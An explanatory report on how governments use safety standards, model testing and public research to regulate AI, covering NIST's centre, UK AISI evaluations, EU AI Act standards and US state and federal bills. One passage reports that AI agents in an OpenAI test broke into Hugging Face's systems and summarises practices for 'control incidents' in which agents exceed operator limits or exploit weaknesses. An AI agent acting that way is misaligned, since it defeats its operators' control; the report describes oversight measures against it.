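# Safety standards, mandatory testing and public safety research as tools of AI regulation

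## Standards, testing and public research: what each instrument is

Governments use safety standards, model testing and publicly funded research to try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The dangers legislators name most often are help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control. The rules mostly apply to developers, the companies that train AI models, and especially to the few that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of the debate is about who should control each tool and how much legal force it should have.

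### The three instruments

A standard is a written, agreed specification of how to do or check something. For example, British Standard 1363, which the British Standards Institution first published in 1947, covers household plugs and sockets. It fixes the size and spacing of the plug's three pins and requires a fuse in the plug and shutters over the live holes of the socket. The standard has no legal force of its own, but safety regulations in 1994 required new household appliances to come with a plug that conforms to it.

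No AI standard is as exact as one that sets the spacing of pins. Most describe a process for how a company should look for risks, record them and decide who is responsible for them. Many of the best-known texts are guidelines, which an agency can write alone, while a standard requires agreement among many parties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, writes voluntary guidelines and supports international technical standards that it describes as voluntary and market-driven.

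A test measures how a particular product behaves. The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and records what the collision does to the body. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares this with the looser testing of AI. The equivalent for an AI model is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures such as trained refusals and filters that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

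The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models from the leading companies, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four techniques. In automated evaluations, a model answers sets of questions, and a language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute runs the less resource-intensive tests first. An automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks, and worrying results lead to manual work that can last several more weeks.

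AI evaluations measure danger less directly than crash tests do, which matters for everything built on them. A road safety agency can wreck a car and measure the injury to the dummy, but nobody can safely let a model help cause a large disaster and measure the outcome. Testers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, and they have to show with separate evidence that success on these tasks correlates with success on the dangerous ones.

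Public safety research is safety research that the state carries out or pays for. A public health laboratory, for example, works out which strain of influenza is circulating, develops test methods that hospitals can use, and warns ministers of an outbreak. It can do this without waiting for a company to submit a product. In AI, UK AISI built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and released it as open source for other testers. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on AI testing and evaluation. Research differs from testing in that it produces methods and knowledge that apply to many models, rather than a result about one. The two overlap in practice, because much of the state's AI research is about how to test.

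### Who does what

These instruments involve four roles. A standards body writes the specification, a tester measures products, a regulator makes binding rules and punishes those who break them, and a research funder pays for new knowledge. Different organisations can fill these roles. For the British plug, a private standards body owns the text of the standard, commercial laboratories test the product, and local trading standards officers enforce the law. The US road safety agency combines several roles by running crash tests, publishing the data and setting the national safety standards.

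In AI, standards, testing and research are combined even more closely. The US centre for AI standards and testing is part of NIST and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, evaluates American and foreign models, and serves as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research. A list of NIST announcements shows that the centre has issued practices for handling incidents during training, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

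Part of the reason is that few people can do the work. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the centre as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and a government that has one such group will ask it to write guidance as well as run tests. UK AISI also considers the science of testing too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe, so each round of tests is also an experiment in testing, and the lessons feed directly into guidelines. A state tester can also draw on classified knowledge of how an attacker would proceed, which a private standards committee does not normally have.

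Neither the US centre nor UK AISI has direct regulatory powers, as Transformer points out, and no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the US centre's findings. Congress has never formally authorised the US centre. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill that would authorise it and keep guidelines, standards, evaluation and the monitoring of AI progress together in one centre.

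CAISI's remit also includes representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that fits poorly with neutral measurement. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and, unlike CAISI, has regulatory powers. Separate European standards organisations draft the technical standards.

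### The steps of compulsion

Voluntary guidance is the least binding instrument, since a company may follow, adapt or ignore it. Voluntary promises are similar. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and the US centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

The next instrument is required publication. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write a safety framework and publish it, with redactions where necessary. The framework states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them, but the company still chooses most of its contents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that neither law requires an outside check. Drafts of both required developers to use third-party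 evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement before the final text. S.B. 53 now requires developers only to disclose whether they used one.

A required audit is a review by an outside party, such as the one Illinois S.B. 315 mandates. The EU AI Act falls between requiring publication and requiring an audit. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them but, CSIS notes, does not require a third party to do so.

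The strictest instrument is prior approval, under which a company may not release a product until an authority agrees. Most countries regulate medicines this way. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models. US federal policy has since stayed well short of licensing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a review in June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary and short of licensing or preclearance.

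A standard or a test can sit on any of these steps:

| Step | What a standard does there | What a test does there |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Gives a company a method it may use | Takes place if the company invites the tester |
| Required publication | Gives a company something to declare that it follows | Gives a company results that it must disclose |
| Required audit | Gives the auditor a yardstick | Supplies the auditor with evidence, or forms part of the audit |
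| Prior approval | Sets the conditions for release | Decides whether the product meets them |

Car crash tests are used with different degrees of legal force. The US agency publishes star ratings, which inform buyers but do not restrict sales. Federal safety standards bind every manufacturer, but manufacturers certify their own compliance. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before it goes on sale. The physical test can be much the same in all three cases, so knowing that someone favours "testing" tells us little about what they want the law to do. Greater legal force also does not guarantee a better test, since a thorough voluntary evaluation may reveal more than a shallow mandatory one.

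Public research does not by itself compel anyone, but it depends on access to models and company data, which the law can require or leave to companies' goodwill.

The requirement a government announces can also differ from what companies face in practice. In October 2026 the White House declared that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents, and called this a national security obligation. The statement named no penalty for noncompliance, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

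### A short chronology

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first binding federal reporting duties for developers of frontier models, drawing on the Defense Production Act of 1950. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their safety tests. NIST was to write the guidance for those tests. The order combined guidelines, testing and a duty to report, but it gave no agency a general power to stop a release based on the results.

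Two days later the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week, the American one within NIST.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duties, but the US AI Safety Institute survived under other names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. NIST's consortium of outside partners had already dropped "safety" from its title,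 according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

The names partly reflect priorities. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model acts on human values, towards AI security. CAISI has been asked to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its daily work seems to have changed less than the vocabulary, since sources told Transformer in 2026 that the US centre was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

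### What "effective" can mean

People who call a standard or a testing regime effective may have any of four things in mind.

Adoption is the easiest to measure, by counting the companies that signed the commitment, cite the standard or give the tester access. It is also the weakest evidence of an instrument's effect, because a company can adopt a text that requires nothing new.

Changed company practice means that a developer did something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release or repairing a safeguard. This is hard to establish because it requires knowing what the developer would have done anyway. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Such a law can have nearly full adoption while changing little at first, though it may stop companies from abandoning the practice later, when competition makes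 it expensive.

A laboratory that changes nothing inside a company may still be worth its budget if it improves government decisions, for example by alerting ministers to a danger in time to prepare hospitals or warn the operators of power grids. To show this benefit, an evaluator has to trace a finding to a decision, which is difficult because many of the relevant documents are secret.

The other measures are meant to lead to less harm, which is the hardest result to show when disasters are rare. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so a safety feature that prevents a tenth of those deaths has a clear effect on the statistics. The US state bills on frontier AI target events with more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. If, purely for illustration, the chance of such an event is 2 per cent a year and a law cuts it to 1 per cent, the probability of ten years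 without a disaster is about 82 per cent without the law (0.98¹⁰) and about 90 per cent with it (0.99¹⁰). A decade without a disaster is therefore likely either way and is weak evidence that the law worked. It would take about 150 years without a disaster to rule out the old 2 per cent risk from the record alone at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Even if the law had halved the risk, a disaster would probably occur in that time, since the chance of avoiding one for 150 years is only about 22 per cent (0.99¹⁵⁰).

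The calculation also assumes that the underlying risk stays constant, but in AI it changes because each generation of models brings new abilities and new users. Evaluators therefore look at things that happen often enough to count, such as near misses, smaller incidents and the results of tests on new models. These help predict rare disasters only to the extent that small failures and disasters share the same causes.

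## The case for regulating through technical standards

Supporters of regulating AI through technical standards argue that legislators should set the law's goals, such as preventing discrimination by software that sorts job applications, and that engineers and other specialists should write standards describing how companies can meet them. The specialists can then revise the standards as the technology changes, without any change to the statute.

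The European Union has regulated many products through technical standards since 1985. Before then, its legislators tried to settle each product's technical details themselves, which often took years. Under the newer method, a law states "essential requirements" and private standards bodies supply the specifications. The European Commission extended the method to AI when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It argued that companies should be free to choose their technical solutions so that they could keep up with scientific progress. A company may follow a European standard, use another specification or rely on its own engineering judgement, provided its system meets the law's requirements.

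### The argument for expert committees

Cihon (2019) made an early and detailed case for regulating AI through technical standards in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. He worried that countries would compete for AI companies by keeping their rules loose. He saw no need to design a new world regulator, because bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already write standards that companies follow in most countries.

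Specialists have more influence on these bodies' committees than in legislatures, because they help to write the rules instead of only giving advice. Anyone who wants to change a draft generally has to give a technical reason. The committees work by consensus, which does not require unanimity, and they often reach it through small changes to the text. Cihon expected this to help with AI, where researchers disagree about which methods are mature enough to standardise.

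International standards also spread across borders. World Trade Organization rules require members, in most cases, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Governments can demand compliance in purchasing contracts, and large companies can demand it of their suppliers. Standards may also build trust between rivals, since a laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard tells competitors something about its precautions without revealing its research.

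Manufacturers follow connection standards out of self-interest, because a phone that cannot connect to other phones is nearly useless. Companies can have much less reason to follow safety standards. The choice can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run a three-month safety test. If both run it, neither falls behind. If only one runs it, that developer falls three months behind the other. Each therefore has a reason to skip the test whatever the other does.

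Cihon concluded that standards of this kind need outside enforcement. He expected market pressure to be weakest in activities furthest from a sale, such as basic research, and noted that the leading AI laboratories were absent from standards work at the time. A law that refers to the standard can provide that enforcement, which is the main reason to regulate through standards instead of merely encouraging them.

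Another reason for businesses to support international standards is that a company selling in thirty countries would rather meet one specification than thirty. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that countries are developing divergent AI laws and even divergent standards. It argues that international, market-driven standards can serve governments with quite different approaches to oversight.

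*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found general agreement that standards matter for the safety of frontier AI, but little clarity about which type of standard would help. International work on standards had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns. The case for standards is therefore easier to make for ordinary business software than for the most capable models.

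### Frameworks for managing risk

Congress told NIST at the start of 2021 to write what became the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides risk management into four functions. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants might apply them as follows. Under "govern", its managers adopt policies, assign responsibility and decide how much risk the company will accept. Under "map", staff record what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong, for instance by learning from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Under "measure", they test for those problems, for instance by comparing the scores of equally qualified men and women. Under "manage", the company decides what to do about the results, which may mean retraining the model or withdrawing it.

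The framework breaks the four functions into 72 desired outcomes but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Two firms can both follow it carefully, find the same gap between men and women in their systems' results, and reach opposite decisions about release. But this flexibility also lets almost any organisation use the framework, and legislators can attach legal effects to it, as Texas did in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's companion guidance on generative AI.

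ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation must assess its risks, compare its controls with a list in an annex, justify any listed controls it omits, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows for certification, in which an outside body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if it passes. The certificate covers the organisation's way of working, not any particular model.

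A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could still fall short of European law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures that covers a product from design to monitoring after sale. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. It found that neither standard contains the required procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities, or a strategy for complying with the Act. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need another standard. The gaps are still plausible, because an international standard would not normally include the reporting duties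 of one jurisdiction's law.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats the most powerful general-purpose models separately from high-risk products such as hiring software. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

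These duties have applied since August 2025. No harmonised standard existed to explain them, so the EU used a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

A company that follows the Code's safety chapter first writes a safety framework. It must consider at least four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it sets levels of risk in advance and states which it would accept. It then evaluates the model, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, it reports its reasoning to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral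 signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The Code makes the general wording of Article 55 much more concrete, although the company still chooses the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The Code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity.

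The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve codes through an implementing act, a binding decision that could have made the Code valid across the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes had too little legal effect to need formal approval. A complainant had asked for the Code to be approved this way, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 that included the question, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

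### How a European standard gains legal force

The making of EN 18286:2026, a standard for quality management systems, shows how a privately written text acquires legal force in the EU. The Commission began by asking two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), to write standards for the AI Act. It made the request in May 2023, before Parliament and the member states had agreed the final law, and amended it in January 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

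CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose second working group drafted the text on quality management. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to the committee. Seventeen other organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC, have partner or liaison status and can comment on drafts. The national bodies then consult within their own countries and vote.

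The Commission assesses whether a finished standard meets the request and the law. Its consultants also review drafts so that the committee can correct problems before the vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October. The whole process took about three years and five months.

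Citation gives the standard its main legal benefit. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the European Commission put it in a draft request to the standards bodies. An authority can still challenge the company, but it has to show why following the standard was not enough. A company that chooses its own method has to demonstrate from the beginning that the method satisfies the law. Most companies therefore have a strong reason to use the standard, even though it is voluntary.

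### A maker of hiring software

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The AI Act classifies the software as high-risk because it evaluates people for employment. The company buys the standard EN 18286 and builds its quality management system around it.

The provider's quality management system sets out who is responsible for legal compliance and how engineers must verify a new version before release. It includes procedures for collecting and checking training data, monitoring the software once customers are using it, and reporting serious incidents. If an employer complains that the software ranks women unusually low, the system should ensure that someone investigates, records the findings and decides on a correction. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the Irish law firm, confirms that a provider who implements the standard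 is presumed to conform with Article 17.

The Act's other requirements remain, and the company must meet them by other means:

| Duty under the AI Act | Does EN 18286 create a presumption that the company meets it? |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Yes |
| Managing the software's own risks (Article 9) | No |
| Quality of training data, including checks for bias (Article 10) | No |
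| Technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12) | No |
| Instructions for employers and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | No |
| Conformity assessment, signed declaration, CE marking and registration (Articles 43 and 47 to 49) | No, the company must complete these steps itself |

EN 18286 overlaps with several of these subjects because a quality system must include procedures for managing risk and data. However, having a procedure for checking bias does not show that the software is unbiased. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard "one of the first building blocks" and lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas the wider set of standards will support.

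For hiring software, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certifier. The amending regulation also lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, which the Act originally offered only to microenterprises. Employers who use the software have separate duties, such as telling applicants that they are using it, and the manufacturer's compliance with a standard cannot fulfill those.

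### Late standards and a later law

Under the European timetable, standards were supposed to be ready before the duties began. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, and the main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 only three weeks before that date, and most of the companion standards did not yet exist.

The European Union's amending regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, legislators said the delay was mainly because standards and other guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the national authorities that were to enforce the law. They concluded that keeping the original date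 would raise the cost of compliance too much.

Late standards therefore explain only part of the delay. Companies could in theory have complied by their own methods, but legislators judged that the law could not sensibly start without the supporting texts, so in practice its start depended partly on the progress of a private committee.

The delay reduces protection for longer than sixteen months, because software already on sale when the duties begin can stay on the market without meeting them until its maker changes the design significantly. If the hiring company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new employers in 2029. Each month of delay lets more products qualify for this exemption.

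Supporters of standards can reply that companies have used the time to prepare. TechCentral.ie's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services. In it, 49 per cent said the postponement had not changed their work on AI governance, and 4 per cent said they had slowed or paused it. Another 14 per cent welcomed the relief because they were already behind. The evidence is limited because compliance staff in banks are probably better prepared than software start-ups and were describing their own work.

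A stronger reply is that, under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. However, the recitals list common specifications among the documents that were late. Legislators have nonetheless increased their reliance on standards. The amending regulation directs the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws together.

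### Who decides the value questions

Some critics object to the method itself, not just its slowness. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. These bodies have little experience with fundamental rights, Parliament cannot veto their standards, and consumer groups and trade unions often lack the money and expertise to take part effectively. Companies would then assess themselves against those standards.

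A technical specification can decide a moral question, as when it sets the test for bias in hiring software. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 100 men (20 per cent) and 70 women (14 per cent). The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 80 per cent suggests possible discrimination, so the software would need to put forward at least 80 women to pass. But if the software predicts job performance equally well for both groups, it would already pass a standard that required equal accuracy. Engineers can calculate both measures, but technical expertise alone cannot settle which one the law should require.

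Defenders answer that the legislature has already made the basic choices. The Act requires companies to examine their data for bias, and discrimination law still applies to an employer whatever standard the software maker followed. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and a member state or Parliament can formally object to one. EN 18286 also leaves fewer moral choices to its drafters than a standard on bias would, because it mostly concerns procedures.

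Supporters of standards can also point out that without one, someone still has to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. Under a general law or the NIST framework, that is often the company selling the software. A committee that includes a union and a consumer group is arguably more accountable than the company's managers. This is a good reply to people who would leave the choice to companies, but not to critics who want legislators or a public regulator to make it, as US agencies did with their 80 per cent rule.

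### Openness in drafting

The case for standards committees depends on outsiders being able to see what they do. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission on 27 November to make the drafting of EU AI standards more transparent. Her findings carry political weight but do not bind the Commission.

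The case began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group argued that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who is working on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced representation of interests.

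The Commission and the standards bodies have a partial answer. In a May 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the process and what its officials do in JTC 21. ANEC said that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for stronger consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Liaison status lets such groups comment, but the national bodies hold the votes. Without a public record, a reader of the finished standard cannot tell which comments changed the text or who opposed them.

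Access to the text is also limited. DIN (2026) sold even the draft from €149.80, which is trivial for a software company but a barrier for a job applicant or a small charity. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety standards that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Publishing drafters' names and meeting minutes would extend that reasoning to the drafting process. This might discourage some companies from speaking frankly, but the EU could still regulate through standards.

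### Speed and legal effect

A body that does not need agreement from dozens of countries can write guidance faster. On 16 October 2026, two days after EN 18286 became applicable, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. About three months earlier, agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

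The practices define a "control incident" as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. According to the National Law Review, the agent causes the problem in a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

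The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Before a training run, developers should give agents only the access they need and assume the agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. During the run, they should monitor the agent's actions and reasoning, and place "canaries", which trigger an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it should not be. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, pause similar agents and check key facts with people and with models from a different family. They should restart only after verifying that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident. The recovery should not train the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

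The three-month interval overstates how quickly the agencies worked. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices build on a NIST workshop in May 2026, before the July incidents, and on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They also adapt existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents. Counted from the workshop, the work took about five months, which is still far less than the European standard needed:

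| Document | Work began | Completed | Time | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | May 2023 | October 2026 | about 41 months | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | about 2 years | None by itself |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | about 9 months | Signatories may rely on it, without a presumption |
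| US incident practices | May 2026 | October 2026 | about 5 months | None by itself |

The table suggests that texts with more legal effect take longer, but it cannot show how much time the formal process added, since the documents also differ in subject and length. The delay is partly deliberate, because a text that shifts the burden of proof in an entire market needs wider consultation than advice that companies may ignore.

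Slow revision matters less for some subjects than for others. The principle that a company should investigate complaints about its hiring software will probably still hold in five years, but a method for testing frontier models may be obsolete within one. Experts can update the detail of a European standard without a new statute, but the update can still take years. It requires a new round of drafting and voting, and the new edition needs its own citation before it creates a presumption. For frontier models, this favours codes and guidelines over harmonised standards, at least until the testing methods settle.

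Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force without a formal process. The National Law Review article predicts that the ten practices will become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, though the agencies expressly say that the document is not legal or compliance guidance. If the prediction is right, developers will face rules that three agencies wrote in a few months, with comments from an industry consortium but no vote by a legislature. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection about private committees in Europe would then also apply, in a milder form, to the faster American method.

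## The case for company safety plans checked by licensed outside verifiers

European standards bodies took more than three years to finish one standard on quality management, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time. Some people who want binding rules for frontier models conclude that companies should write the detailed rules themselves. Each developer would publish a safety framework, the law would require the company to follow it, and qualified outsiders would check whether it did.

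Supporters argue that developers know their own systems best. If a developer notices during training that a model has become much better at breaking into computer systems, its engineers know which test revealed this, how reliable the test is and which safeguards they have already tried. A regulator would have to learn all this from them, and a rule based on last year's models might not cover the problem. But the same knowledge lets a company choose tests that its model will pass, so supporters also want outside verifiers.

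### Regulation as a market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the expertise to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to voters. Under their proposal, a government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one.

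For self-driving cars, for example, a government might set a limit of five deaths per billion kilometres. One private regulator might test cars in simulation, while another analyses data from cars on the road. Each has a reason to invent better and cheaper methods, because car makers can switch to a competitor. The government compares the death rates of the fleets each regulator supervises and can withdraw a regulator's licence. If each fleet drives ten billion kilometres a year, the limit allows 50 deaths, and a fleet with twice the permitted death rate would have about 100. Chance alone would almost never produce that gap, so the government could identify a lax regulator within a year.

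The disasters that frontier AI laws target are too rare for this comparison to work. The government would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the technical knowledge it hoped to get from the market. It could use smaller incidents as a rough measure of outcomes, but competition might meanwhile reward the least demanding verifier. For frontier AI, the proposal therefore depends heavily on how well the government licenses verifiers.

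### What the state laws require

California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, went well beyond safety plans. It would have placed duties on companies that provide computing power as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which proposed that outside experts evaluate models, according to CSIS. A year later he signed a lighter law, S.B. 53.

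S.B. 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

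New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's S.B. 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and does not protect whistleblowers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. These laws therefore rely less on fines than on publicity, which lets researchers, journalists and customers compare a company's plan with its conduct. But outsiders can check only the conduct they can see. Illinois S.B. 315 addresses this limitation by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

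Two California measures from September 2026 concern the verifiers. As State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, S.B. 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. That version is the closest any state bill has come to Hadfield and Clark's market, though it rewarded developers for taking part instead of requiring them to. A.B. 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, originally proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct.

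### A developer under the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts lead the work on a federal version. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, summarised in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

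The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and groups their developers by size. Each group also has the duties of the groups of smaller developers.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
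| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed independent verifier for continuous assessment |

Calder, an imaginary company, has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development over the past three years. It belongs to the top group and has every duty in the table.

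Calder has a year from the bill's enactment to publish its framework. The framework must explain how Calder decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how Calder protects model weights and responds to incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements for all frameworks. If Calder later makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish its reasons.

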